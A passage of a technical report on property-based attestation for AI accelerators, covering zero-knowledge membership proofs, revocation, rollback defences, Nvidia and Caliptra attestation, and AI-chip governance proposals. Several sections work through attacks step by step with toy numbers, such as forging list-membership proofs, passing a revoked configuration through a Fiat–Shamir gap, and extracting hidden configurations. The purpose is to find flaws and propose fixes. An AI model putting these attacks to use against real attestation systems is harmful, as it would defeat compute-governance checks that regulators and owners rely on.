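If *b* is 0, *v* goes on the left, and if *b* is 1, it goes on the right. A third constraint, b × (1 − b) = 0, allows no other value. If the developer leaves it out, a host can prove that an unapproved configuration is on the list. For example, suppose the tree contains the neighbouring values 4 and 9, and the host has the unapproved value 6. The host claims that its neighbour is 7 and sets *b* to −2. The left value becomes 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 and the right value becomes 7 − 2 × (−1) = 9. These match the tree, and the rest of the path is genuine, so the proof is accepted. The same trick works for any value and any tree.

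Ordinary testing would miss this, as it would miss absent length checks in the 2006 protocol. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh took this part of their program from Tornado Cash, a blockchain project whose code had already been audited. Virtual machines prevent many such mistakes in individual programs, but a missing constraint in the simulated processor could affect every program that runs on it. Automata added a third virtual machine partly to avoid depending on a single proof system. A cautious verifier could require proofs from two independent systems, which would take roughly as much computation as both proofs combined.

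### Who runs the setup

The polynomial test is safe only if the host cannot predict x. Groth16 fixes x during a setup phase and publishes values that let people make and check proofs without learning it. Anyone who kept x could forge proofs. If a host knew that x would be 10, it could choose E(x) = 504 and Q(x) = 1 for every x. The equation would hold at 10 even though all three constraints failed.

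Several parties can run the setup together so that x stays secret unless all of them collude. Lu and Sun suggest a consortium that generates the keys and also audits the constraints. A regulator that is the only verifier could run the setup alone, since forged proofs would harm nobody else. Owners would then need to check that the published values are well formed, because malformed values might leak the owners' secrets.

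Groth16 needs a new setup whenever the constraints change. Lu and Sun build the reference values into the constraints, so a new firmware release could require new keys. Making the root of a hash tree a public input avoids this, because the publisher can change the root without changing the constraints. With a virtual machine, one setup for the simulated processor can cover every program.

Frigo and shelat avoided a secret setup because they thought it would be difficult or impossible to get many organisations to agree on trusted parameters. Longfellow's security relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves, so a quantum computer should not break the proof system. However, a quantum computer could still forge the ECDSA signatures that Longfellow checks. If accelerators change to a quantum-resistant signature such as ML-DSA, developers will have to write constraints for that too.

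### Making proofs for a whole fleet

The computer that makes the proof needs the report, the certificate and the configuration. The owner has to trust this computer, but the verifier does not, as in the 2006 protocol. An outside proving service would see what the device runs. A data centre's owner can avoid this by running its own proving servers. The owner already knows the firmware on its machines, so using these servers discloses nothing new, and the accelerators only have to produce their usual reports.

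If 10,000 accelerators each attest once an hour, generating the proofs at Longfellow's speed would take one phone-class processor 3.25 hours per round, so the owner would need four running continuously. The verifier would need about two more and would receive 3 gigabytes of proofs each round. Groth16 proofs of the size that Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh report would total only 8 megabytes, and each takes less than a millisecond to check. But at eight hours per proof, the owner would need 80,000 servers to keep up.

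Slow proofs also weaken the evidence. A device could restart with different firmware while its host is still computing the proof, and the nonce would not reveal this. The risk is small if the proof takes one second, but if it takes eight hours, the verifier may learn about a configuration that the device stopped using hours earlier.

An owner can cut the verifier's work by putting many reports into one proof. The host still has to prove each signature, so batching only slightly reduces the total proving work, but the verifier receives one short proof for an entire rack. If one device failed, the host could not produce the proof for the batch, and the owner would have to find that device and prove the remaining reports again.

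## Revoking certificates, updating firmware and preventing rollback

A certificate issuer may approve a firmware release and later learn that it has a serious flaw. With binary attestation, the verifier can put the release's hash on a deny list and reject it. Imamura notes that such lists are useful for excluding library versions with severe vulnerabilities and for blocking known malware. With property-based attestation, the verifier sees neither the hash nor the certificate, so it can't check either against a deny list.

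The issuer can issue short-lived certificates or publish a new list of approved configurations for each period. It can also publish a list of revoked configurations and have each machine prove that its configuration is not on it.

### Certificates that expire

Sadeghi and Stüble called short validity periods a "simple but unsatisfying" solution. The issuer stops renewing the flawed release's certificate, and if certificates last a week, the last one expires within seven days.

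The certificates that Chen and colleagues designed in 2006 have no expiry date, but an issuer could add one by signing the validity period as an extra number, which the host would reveal. All certificates for a period must expire on the same day, or a verifier could recognise a release by its expiry date. For the device with 1,024 configurations, a full set of new certificates takes about 630 kilobytes each week. Adding the period does not make the proof larger, because the verifier already knows it.

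However, the issuer can no longer go offline after publishing its certificates. If it misses a week, sound machines fail along with flawed ones.

Expiry also works poorly with a boot loader that records properties. The owner can set the machine's clock back, so the boot loader has to record the certificate's validity period and leave the verifier to check it against the current time. The boot loader records this period only at start-up, so certificates that last a week would require weekly restarts.

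### A new list for each period

A publisher of approved configurations can drop a flawed release by issuing a new list. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted proofs of membership to support both revoking configurations and adding new ones. With a hash tree, the verifier only has to replace the 32-byte root, but every machine needs a new path, because replacing one entry changes one hash in every other entry's path. A machine can download the whole list, about 32 kilobytes for 1,000 entries, and compute the path itself, so the server doesn't learn its configuration.

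The publisher can issue an emergency list at any time instead of waiting for certificates to expire. But an attacker who blocks the verifier's downloads could keep it using an old root, so the publisher should sign each root together with a date, and the verifier should reject old ones. Machines will fail verification until they fetch the new list. The verifier can avoid this by accepting both the old and new roots for a day, but it would then also accept the flawed release for that day.

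### Proving that a configuration is not on the revoked list

In Chen and colleagues' 2006 protocol, certificates instead stay valid indefinitely. The issuer usually publishes the revoked configurations, and the host proves that the configuration in its commitment differs from each of them. For this proof, Chen and colleagues adapted a technique by Camenisch and Shoup for proving that two secret exponents are unequal.

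The commitment is still C = g^cs × h^r mod P. The protocol adds a third public number, *f*, that generates the same group.

1. For each revoked configuration cs_j, both sides compute G_j = C / g^(cs_j).
2. The host sends F = f^r.
3. The host picks a random number β and sends D_j = h^(r×β) / G_j^β for each entry.
4. The host proves in zero knowledge that it formed F and every D_j correctly from the numbers in its commitment.
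5. The verifier checks the proof and rejects the machine if any D_j equals 1.

Substituting the formula for C shows why this works:

D_j = g^(β × (cs_j − cs))

If cs_j is the machine's own configuration, the exponent is zero and D_j is 1. For any other entry, D_j is 1 only if β is zero, in which case every D_j is 1 and the verifier rejects the machine anyway.

In the toy group with modulus 23, the machine runs configuration 5 with random number 4, and its commitment is 16. The revoked configurations are 3 and 7, so G₁ = 2 and G₂ = 3. With β = 2, the host computes h^(4×2) = 6 and sends D₁ = 6 / 2^2 = 13 and D₂ = 6 / 3^2 = 16. If configuration 5 were also on the list, its G would be 12 and its D would be 6 / 12^2 = 1.

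Without the value F, a host on a revoked configuration could replace r × β, the correct exponent for *h*, with some other number α and get a D_j that is not 1. The proof prevents this by including the equation f^α = F^β, which holds only if α equals r × β.

The TPM's only role in this check is to make and sign the original commitment. The proof grows with the list. With a 1,632-bit modulus, each D_j takes 204 bytes, so 100 revoked entries take 20,400 bytes. F, the challenge and the answers add about 500 bytes.

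### A gap in the challenge hash

In the published protocol, the Fiat–Shamir hash that produces the challenge covers *g*, *h*, the commitment, F and the opening values, but not the D_j values or the verifier's nonce.

Such a hash commits the prover only to the values it covers. The prover can choose any other value after learning the challenge, and here this lets it get a revoked configuration accepted.

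Suppose the machine on configuration 5 is checked against a list that contains 5. An honest host must send D = 1 for that entry. A dishonest host can do the following, with all calculations modulo 23.

1. It takes β = 2 and α = 4 × 2 = 8, and picks the masks 3 and 1. The correct opening value is 3^3 / 12^1 = 8, but the host puts 9 into the hash instead.
2. Suppose the hash is 2. The host computes its answers in the normal way, as 3 + 2 × 8 = 19 and 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.
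3. The verifier will compute 3^19 / (12^5 × D^2), which is 8 / D^2. The host needs this to equal 9, so it sends D = 12.

The verifier obtains 9, gets the same hash and sees that 12 is not 1, so it accepts. The host formed everything else in the proof honestly. The method also works with full-sized numbers, because anyone who knows the order of the group can take the necessary root. The protocol requires the host to send the D_j values before it computes the hash, but this does not prevent the attack because the host can work out both in advance.

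The fix is to hash the whole statement: the group parameters, *f*, the commitment, F, the revoked list, every D_j, the opening values and both nonces. If the host then changed a D_j, the challenge would change too. Leaving out the nonce is less serious if the verifier checks that the commitment is the one the TPM has just signed, because that signature covers the nonce. Chen and colleagues refer readers to an extended version of the paper for the security proof, and implementers should check which values the hash in that version includes.

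### What the check reveals

The revocation check can also disclose the configuration it is meant to hide. The verifier sees which D_j equals 1, so if a host runs the check with a revoked configuration, the verifier learns exactly which one it is. A verifier that lists every known release as revoked can learn the configuration in one query, whereas it would need several with a ring signature. The host knows the list and its own configuration, so it should compare them first and refuse to continue if they match.

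A second leak affects machines that are not on the list. The host uses the same β for every entry, so the D_j values are related. In the example, D₂ / D₁ = 16 / 13 = 3. The two revoked numbers differ by 4, so 3 must be the fourth power of g^β, and the verifier can calculate that g^β is 4. It then computes 4^(3 − x) for each known configuration *x*, and only configuration 5 gives 13, the value of D₁. This attack works on any list with at least two entries, and the verifier doesn't need to compute a discrete logarithm.

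Choosing a separate β for each entry prevents the leak. The proof must then include a separate pair of answers for each entry, about 160 bytes per pair, and 100 entries take about 37 kilobytes in total.

The protocol requires only that *f* be a generator different from *g* and *h*, so a verifier could supply f = h^2 to learn the configuration. It would receive F = h^(2×r), divide the commitment by g^x for each known configuration *x*, square each result and see which one equals F. Deriving *f* from a public hash function prevents this. Even then, F weakens the commitment's perfect hiding, because someone who can compute discrete logarithms can find *r* from F and then the configuration. An observer could record the exchange and decode it later with a quantum computer.

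With these repairs, the three remedies compare as follows for 1,000 approved or 100 revoked configurations.

| Remedy | Data published each period | Extra data in each attestation | Delay after a decision to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived certificates | 619 kilobytes | None | Up to the certificates' lifetime |
| New hash tree | 32 kilobytes | None | Until verifiers fetch the new root |
| Proof against a revoked list | 2 kilobytes | 37 kilobytes | Until verifiers fetch the new list |

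A machine that attests once an hour would send about 6 megabytes of revocation proofs a week, ten times the size of a full set of new certificates. Reissuing certificates or changing the tree is therefore preferable when machines attest often. A revocation list is more attractive if attestations are rare or the issuer cannot sign regularly.

### Who controls the revoked list

Chen and colleagues let the host and verifier negotiate the list of revoked configurations instead of using a public one, so the check needs no trusted third party. But this conflicts with Sadeghi and Stüble's requirement of non-discrimination, because a verifier could add a competitor's secure release to the list and reject every machine that runs it. The verifier could also change the list between queries to work out which configuration a host runs, as it can with lists of approved configurations.

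An issuer with sole control has a different conflict of interest, because each revocation shows that it approved something flawed. A manufacturer that certifies its own firmware may also want to delay an expensive recall.

Using one published list for every verifier limits both problems. Its publisher could give a reason for each entry and accept evidence from verifiers, researchers and other issuers. The owner's software would accept only a list with the publisher's signature and a recent date. A verifier could report a secret vulnerability to the publisher in confidence, and the publisher could add the hash first and the explanation later. The publisher would still have considerable power, so vendors need a way to appeal.

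Imamura describes a code transparency service that records signed claims about software in a public append-only ledger and returns receipts. If the publisher registered each revocation list there, an owner could demand the receipt as evidence that the verifier was using a list the public could inspect.

### Revoking chips and audit platforms

The equipment used to attest firmware can be compromised even when the firmware is sound. The remedy for a broken security chip is to revoke its key. Imamura's audit certificates depend on the protected hardware that ran the audit. If its maker revokes a version of that platform after a compromise, certificates from that version stop passing verification, and the developer must rerun the audit on a repaired platform. Replacing a certificate that links source code to a compiled file requires a new build. If that build produces a different file, the developer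 must also redeploy it on every machine. A reproducible build, which gives an identical file each time, avoids the redeployment.

### Rollback to an older release

In a rollback attack, someone returns a machine to an older release with a known flaw. If the verifier checks a current list, the old release fails attestation. But no verifier takes part when a machine opens its own sealed data. With property-based sealing, a thief could reinstall a flawed release that still has a certificate, let it unseal the data, and then exploit the flaw to copy the data.

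Sadeghi and Stüble's update procedure has this gap. Their attestation service holds a secret key that works only under its current configuration. To install an update, the owner presents a certificate that the new configuration has the same property, and the service binds the key to that configuration. The procedure does not require the new configuration to be a later release, so it would also move the key back to an old one.

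Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues (2009), in *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture*, address rollback for boot loaders that record properties. They claim that their solution is secure even if the TPM's owner is untrusted and that it doesn't need to contact a trusted third party, a combination they say earlier approaches could not offer. An owner with administrative control of a TPM may be able to erase and recreate the memory that stores a minimum version. A third party could keep that number out of the owner's reach, but the machine would then need a connection to start. Korthaus and colleagues also apply their architecture to secure boot on phones, so that users can rely on the loaded system being trustworthy.

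A common defence is a monotonic counter, which software can increase but not decrease or reset. A boot loader could use one as follows.

1. The issuer includes a security version number in each certificate and raises it when a release fixes a serious flaw.
2. The boot loader compares this number with the counter and refuses to record the property if the number is lower.
3. After the new release has started successfully, the boot loader raises the counter to the release's number.

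The boot loader should not report the number to the verifier, because it would help to identify the release.

*CRISP* (2024) notes that TPM counters are slow and wear out quickly, and instead uses a counter in a type of flash memory that lasts longer and responds faster. The limits of TPM counters are a problem for a database that increments its counter with every transaction, but much less so for firmware, since even monthly security updates would need only 120 increments in ten years.

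A stricter rule requires a stored version to match the counter exactly. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) protects a database this way. The service starts only if the database's version equals the counter, then increases the counter before it accepts requests. It raises the database's version only when it shuts down properly. If both start at 7, the counter goes to 8, and an old copy of the database with version 7 no longer works. But a power failure also leaves the database at 7, so the service will not restart. Its designers assumed well-maintained hosts with few unplanned stops. A firmware check that accepts any version at or above the counter avoids this problem.

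The policy that locks a TPM 2.0 key can include a similar condition. With the PolicyNV command, an authority can approve release 7 only while a number in the TPM's memory is 7 or lower. Once release 8 has raised the number, the TPM blocks use of the key under release 7. The owner must not be able to lower or recreate that number.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, criticise defences that treat every rollback as malicious, because operators sometimes need to roll back to recover from corruption or misconfiguration. Giving firmware a security version number separate from its release number lets owners undo some faulty updates. If releases 8 and 9 both have security version 4, an owner can return from 9 to 8, but not to release 7, which has security version 3.

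A counter cannot force an update either. A machine that has never run release 8 still has the old counter value and accepts release 7. *Veto* (Röckl, Wagenhäuser and Müller) combines remote attestation with disk encryption to stop outdated system software from booting on edge nodes, computers that network providers place close to their customers. It aims to protect the data on a stolen device, where a check from outside is useful because a thief has no reason to install updates.

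### Between discovery and revocation

These methods take effect only after someone decides to revoke. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw, the vendor takes 30 days to write a fix, a reviewer takes another 10 to examine it, and the issuer gives owners 14 days to install it. If lists change weekly, the flawed release may pass attestation for up to 61 days after the report. Changing the list every hour would shorten this by at most a week.

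Revoking on the first day would shorten the exposure, but every machine on that release would fail attestation before a fix existed. It would also direct attackers to the flawed release. The issuer could instead revoke the certificates for only some properties. Release 7 might lose its certificate for "no known serious flaw" but keep the one for rollback protection, and each verifier could decide whether to accept that during the repair. Announcing the flaw early is easier to justify if attackers are already exploiting it.

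Even if a certificate is revoked promptly, a verifier using property-based attestation cannot tell from its records which machines ran the flawed release before the revocation. The records show only that each machine had an approved configuration, whereas records from binary attestation can be searched for the release itself.

The revocation protocol of Chen and colleagues could fill this gap, because it works on any commitment whose random number the host still has. A verifier that stored the TPM's signed commitments from March could ask in May for a proof that none of them contained release 7. With the repairs described above, the host could answer without revealing what it ran. The host would need to store about 50 bytes for each attestation, and both sides would have to agree beforehand to treat a lost number as a failure.

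## What AI accelerators can attest and which designs fit them

Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU on the market with confidential computing, a mode in which the chip encrypts its traffic with the host and signs reports about its own firmware. Nvidia has published few details of how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. The GPU's report resembles a TPM quote, but some of the differences affect which property-based designs could use it.

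### The report that a GPU signs

During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into each H100's fuses. When the GPU starts, it derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and the measurements of its firmware. It then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

1. The verifier obtains five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one.
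2. It checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key.
4. It reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored with the GPU. It downloads Nvidia's reference manifest for each. A reference manifest is a signed list of the hashes that a healthy device should report.
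5. It compares the measurements in the report with the manifests.

The report has 64 measurement records, each with its own hash, so the verifier does not need an event log as it might with a TPM. An issuer could also certify the GPU's components one at a time. However, the report names the driver and VBIOS versions in plain text, so a verifier who sees it can identify the configuration without looking up any hashes.

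The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a valid certificate chain already proves the broad property that the device is a genuine Nvidia GPU running Nvidia's firmware. That firmware may still have flaws.

### The message format and the manifests

The verifier and the GPU exchange these messages in a format called the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). It comes from DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computer systems. DMTF released version 1.4 in May 2025, according to its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

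Products adopt new versions of SPDM slowly. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and the switch chips that connect GPUs, which still use SPDM 1.1. An earlier edition, Nvidia (2025), lists eight commands that the devices support, including ones for fetching certificates, choosing algorithms and requesting measurements. None of the eight returns a commitment, but SPDM reserves a message type for vendors' own commands, so a vendor could add a command that does without waiting for a new standard.

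The manifests for these network devices follow a draft of CoRIM, the format that S.A.F.E. reviewers also use, and include only measurements that affect security. According to Converge Digest, AMD has said that its MI400 GPU will support the Open Compute Project's attestation guidelines. A proof program written for SPDM reports might therefore work with several manufacturers' chips, though each manufacturer decides what its measurements cover.

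### Keys that change with the firmware

Many devices derive their attestation keys using DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a Trusted Computing Group standard. Chipmakers can build Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that uses DICE, into data-centre processors, GPUs and other accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's draft specification, *Caliptra*, describes how each boot stage produces a key for the next.

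1. Read-only memory (ROM) in the chip derives a permanent identity key from a secret in the fuses. The manufacturer certifies this key.
2. The ROM derives a second identity key, which also depends on random data that the owner can program into the chip. This protects an owner whose chip lost its original secret before delivery.
3. The ROM mixes the current secret with the hash of the first firmware stage and the chip's security state. It derives an attestation key from the result and certifies it with the second identity key.
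4. The first firmware stage repeats the process with the hash of the main Caliptra firmware, known as the runtime firmware.

Each firmware step works roughly like this:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next stage)

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key. Any change to the firmware changes the next secret and every key derived from it. A compromised release therefore cannot obtain the keys of an uncompromised one, and installing a corrected release gives the device new keys. CHIPS Alliance treats this ability to recover as a basic design principle.

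The same feature is a nuisance for property-based attestation, because a visible attestation key changes with every firmware update. Caliptra's certificates also contain the firmware hashes, the device's serial number and a hash of the owner's public key. Even without the hashes, an attestation certificate could reveal the firmware release, because the date on which it becomes valid comes from the firmware's manifest. Nvidia places two firmware hashes in the certificates of its BlueField-3 network processor, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes a check that the firmware identifier in a GPU's attestation certificate matches the GPU's report.

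Some fields in Caliptra's certificates are already close to properties. One shows whether debugging is on, and another gives the firmware's security version number, which several releases can share. A certificate with only those fields would be enough for some verifiers and would not identify a release, as long as its key and dates did not identify it either.

Caliptra measures its own firmware, while the firmware that starts the rest of the chip measures the next piece of code and stores the result in Caliptra. Before its runtime firmware starts, Caliptra can hold eight of these measurements. If the chip submits more, it must disable attestation until the next full restart. The specification lists a chip that submits false measurements as a threat, so a verifier also has to trust the early code outside Caliptra.

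### Software outside the GPU's report

In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer asked why attestation still succeeded after he loaded a modified Nvidia driver. The answer was that the GPU's report covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host. The "driver" manifest lists hashes of that firmware.

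A verifier who wants to check the driver needs a second report from the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works for Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. Intel's TDX isolates the customer's virtual machine and signs a quote containing the machine's measurement, and the verifier checks this quote together with the GPU's report. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* likewise has deployers record the hash of the virtual machine's image separately.

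Hiding the GPU's firmware while showing the CPU's quote may achieve little, because the quote can reveal which driver the machine runs. A complete design has to prove properties of both the GPU and the CPU. Even then, neither report by itself shows where the chip is or which model it is training. Firmware could measure a model file before loading it, but the developer would have to add that step.

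### How the setting differs from a PC

Sadeghi and Stüble's objection that verifiers could exclude rival operating systems by approving only mainstream products is much weaker for accelerators, because one company writes most of an accelerator's firmware. The verifier also needs only a short list of approved versions. If six driver releases and four VBIOS versions are in use, ten manifests cover all 24 combinations. These facts weaken the case for hiding configurations and limit how well any design can hide them. If an operator keeps its whole fleet on one release, a verifier can learn the configuration of thousands of chips from one correct guess.

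The vendor already knows every release, so hiding a configuration from it protects only the information about who has installed what. Verifiers currently reveal some of this information to Nvidia when they request the manifests for the versions in a report, unless they download all the manifests in advance. Because the vendor knows every release, it is a convenient issuer or intermediary, but this doesn't make either role necessary.

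The strongest reason to hide configurations is that attestation could reveal them to parties who know less than the vendor. A foreign inspector, or someone who steals an inspector's records, could learn which data centres are slow to install patches. Because so many chips run the same firmware, those records would also show where a newly discovered flaw could do the most damage. However, if a regulator approves only releases without known serious flaws, learning which approved release a chip runs helps an attacker very little. Hiding configurations matters most in the weeks between the discovery of a flaw and the revocation of the flawed release.

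The early protocols gave consumers some protection from shops and content providers. With AI chips, the verifier may be a regulator, and the owner who holds the chip may be the party under suspicion. This weakens the case for hiding configurations from the verifier. For example, an owner who had found an unreported flaw in an old but approved release could move its chips back to that release. A regulator might ask why if it saw the version numbers, but it would not notice the change if it saw only that the chips satisfied a property. Physical attacks that extract attestation keys defeat every design, whether or not it hides the configuration.

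A regulator that enforces export controls or counts chips also has to know which chip produced each report. A design can still hide which firmware release the chip runs, but knowing the chip makes the release easier to guess. For example, if a chip's attestation key changes the day after Nvidia publishes release 8, the chip was probably updated to that release.

Like a PC of 2004, the virtual machine around the accelerator may contain any operating system, driver and application, and a customer's own image may be unique. The arguments about disclosure, exclusion and long lists therefore remain strong here. A unique image needs to attest a property that many other images share, such as running an approved driver.

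### The five designs compared

In every row of the table, the verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The sizes exclude certificates for the device's keys and are calculated for proofs with 256-bit numbers and a 96-byte P-384 device signature.

| Design | Change to the accelerator | Others who must be trusted | What the verifier learns | Size of the proof | Resistance to quantum computers |
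|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary | None | The intermediary, by both sides, and the issuer | Properties, or one yes or no | One signed answer, often under 1 kilobyte | Yes, with new signatures and encryption |
| Certificate proof (2006) | A command that commits to measurements | The issuer | The property and the issuer | About 1.2 kilobytes | Forgeable, but past proofs stay private |
| Ring signature (2008) | The same command | Whoever judges the listed firmware | That the configuration is on the list | About 650 bytes for ten releases | Forgeable, but past proofs stay private |
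| Boot-time properties or locked keys | New boot firmware, or keys with policies | The issuer and, for boot-time properties, the boot code | The property and the issuer | One ordinary report or signature | Yes, with new signatures |
| General proof over an existing report | None | The issuer or list publisher, and the proof program's developers | The property | Under 1 kilobyte to about 300 kilobytes | Only with a suitable proof system and new signatures |

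#### Using an intermediary

Intermediaries for accelerators already exist. Intel documents a setup for TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs in which an Intel service and an Nvidia service act as independent verifiers. The Nvidia service compares the GPU's evidence with the reference manifests. However, the claims that Nvidia lists include the driver and VBIOS versions, the hardware model, a unique device identifier and whether debugging is on.

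Version 3 of Nvidia's format may offer a way round this because it separates the overall claims from the detailed ones. The overall set includes the verdict, the nonce and a hash of the detailed set. An owner could forward only the overall set and reveal little more than a yes or no. But if a verifier could predict everything in the detailed set except the versions, it could calculate the hash for each known release and see which one matched. A random number in the detailed set would prevent this.

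A positive result from this service also guarantees less than most property profiles would require. A flawed release still matches its own manifest, so it can keep passing unless Nvidia revokes that manifest's certificate.

An owner who does not want Nvidia to see each report can run the intermediary inside the isolated virtual machine that the GPU's confidential mode already requires. The intermediary checks the GPU's report against manifests it has downloaded in advance, then puts the verdict and the regulator's nonce in the field that a TDX quote reserves for outside data. The regulator recognises the intermediary by its measurement. Imamura uses the same kind of evidence for audits and describes it as a hardware-backed form of zero-knowledge proof. It takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the regulator has to trust the CPU's manufacturer as well as the GPU's. The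 virtual machine should contain only the intermediary, because otherwise the machine's measurement will also disclose the customer's software.

#### Adding a commitment command

The protocols of 2006 and 2008 need a root of trust that commits to its measurements and signs the commitment. Adding a command for this to a DICE device is not enough, because the signing key can reveal the configuration. If an attestation key signs the commitment, the verifier needs that key's certificate, which contains firmware hashes. The identity keys do not depend on firmware, but in Caliptra only the ROM can use them, and the ROM cannot be changed after manufacture.

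As a compromise, Caliptra's runtime firmware could commit to the measurements it holds for the rest of the chip and sign the commitment with its own attestation key. The verifier would see which version of Caliptra's firmware the device runs, but not which version of the accelerator's main firmware. This would take only a firmware change, but CHIPS Alliance would have to accept the new command, because it intends chipmakers to adopt the reference code without modification. Vendors would also have to avoid pairing each main firmware release with its own version of Caliptra's firmware, because the Caliptra version would then reveal the main release.

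The existing hardware suits the ring signature better than the certificate proof. Caliptra signs on the P-384 curve, and a Pedersen commitment on that curve uses the same kind of arithmetic. The ring signature works in any suitable group of prime order, but the certificate proof of 2006 requires a group order of more than 402 bits, and P-384's order has only 384 bits. To use the certificate proof, a designer would have to choose another group or rework the length checks that prevent forgery. Whichever group is used, a ring of only a few releases would hide very little.

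#### Deriving keys from properties

A DICE device could combine boot-time properties with locked keys. The runtime firmware would check a property certificate for the accelerator's main firmware, then use the property in place of the firmware hash:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(issuer's key ‖ property))

Releases 7 and 8 would give the same secret, and so the same key and certificate, if Caliptra's own firmware had not changed. The verifier would receive an ordinary signature and learn only the issuer and the property.

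This design loses DICE's automatic recovery. If an attacker exploits release 7 and copies its attestation key, installing release 8 doesn't help, because release 8 has the same key. Including the security version number in the property fixes this. The issuer raises the number after a serious flaw, which gives corrected devices a new key, while releases with the same number remain indistinguishable. The verifier can see when an update raises the number, but the regulator probably wants such updates to be visible.

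#### Proving a property from the GPU's existing report

A general zero-knowledge proof needs no change to the chip, and it can conceal everything that makes a GPU's report awkward, including the version names. The host would show the device identity certificate and prove that it knows the following:

1. An attestation certificate with a valid signature by the device identity key.
2. A report with a valid signature by the attestation key and the verifier's nonce.
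3. A place on the published list for the measurements in that report.

This takes two P-384 signature checks inside the proof. The attestation certificate stays the same until the firmware changes, so the host may be able to prepare that part of the proof in advance. For a report signed through Caliptra, if the owner shows the second identity key, the proof must check four signatures, three on certificates for further keys and one on the report itself. The verifier also cannot look up the revocation status of hidden certificates, so either the host must prove separately that they have not been revoked, or the verifier must rely on checking the visible identity certificate.

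### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer could solve the problems that the 2006 and 2008 protocols rely on, but the damage would mostly affect proofs made after such a machine exists. The protocols' soundness, which prevents a prover from proving a false statement, depends on limits to the prover's computing power. Their secrecy, which prevents a verifier from learning more than the statement, mostly holds regardless of how much computing power the verifier has.

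The toy commitment shows the difference. With *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and modulus 23, a machine on configuration 6 with random number 8 produces the commitment 16. A host with a quantum computer could find that 3^7 is 2 modulo 23. It would then add 7 × (6 − 5) to the random number, which gives 15, or 4 modulo 11. Since 2^5 × 3^4 is also 16 modulo 23, the host could open the commitment to configuration 5 and pass an attestation that it should fail.

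A verifier who recorded the commitment years earlier and now has the same computer learns nothing about the configuration from it, because 16 is equally consistent with every configuration.

Certificates have a similar weakness. A quantum computer could factor the issuer's modulus and take the roots that only the issuer should be able to take. In the small example, anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can compute *A* = 16 and forge a certificate for configuration 6:

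16^13 × 4^6 × 9^3 × 16^4 mod 77 = 25

Here the exponent 13 is the issuer's genuine prime, so the length checks would not expose the forgery.

Old proofs stay secret, except for recorded revocation checks from the 2006 protocol, which include the extra value F. Old commitments also lose their value as evidence, because the host could open them to another release. A regulator that stored them to check later whether a machine had run release 7 could no longer trust the answer.

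For an intermediary, the order of urgency is reversed, and the encryption has to be replaced before the signatures. The device sends its actual measurements over an encrypted channel, and an eavesdropper could record the traffic now and decrypt it later. The encryption therefore has to change before the traffic becomes worth storing, while the signatures can wait until forgery becomes a realistic threat.

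New hardware is beginning to address both problems. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for ML-DSA signatures and for ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method of agreeing on encryption keys, and CHIPS Alliance includes both in Caliptra 2.1. Caliptra's certificates have two signatures, one using ECDSA on P-384 and one using ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. The verifier must require the ML-DSA signature, because if it accepted either one alone, a forger would need to break only the weaker. According to the 2025 edition of Nvidia's documentation, its network devices support only P-384.

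The new signatures are much longer: an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes. The added length hardly matters for designs that use an intermediary or a locked key. It would make the certificate proof nearly five times as long, and a quantum computer could still break the mathematics of the proof itself. A general proof could hide the long signature if it used a quantum-resistant proof system such as Longfellow.

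### Proposals for governing AI chips

Proposals for verifying how companies and states use AI chips are mostly concerned with protecting models and data. Three influential ones take different approaches.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that a security module in each chip check for valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a licence to operate. A report that year from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, covers licences that a chip can check offline and limits on which chips can connect to one another. In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a 2025 design, a processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors an accelerator. Its designers want verification to protect sensitive information, but also want the monitoring system to be open source so that all sides can examine it.

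None of the three is built around property-based attestation. The flexHEG approach is closer to the opposite for its monitoring firmware, because public confidence in that firmware depends on everyone knowing exactly what it is. CNAS's module would have the chip enforce the firmware rule, so a verifier might need an attestation of only the module. This design resembles code control more than a proof about a hidden configuration.

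*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such mechanisms, comes closest to the 2004 idea of property-based attestation. It describes how a developer could prove properties of a workload to a regulator without revealing the model's architecture, training data or weights. The survey classes this as needing research before governments could rely on it, and considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant existing hardware because its protected environment is on the accelerator. However, such a proof only has to hide details of the workload, so the regulator could still see every firmware hash.

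The same distinction applies to recent research that uses the word "property". In *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, the verifier gets a measurement from the machine and a property's reference values from a trusted authority, then checks whether the measurement is among them. The verifier therefore sees the measurement as well as learning the property. Imamura suggests certifying a model's score on a safety benchmark while keeping the weights private and showing their hash. Either approach could hide the measurement with a ring signature or a general proof, but neither published design does.

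### Chip-security legislation in the United States

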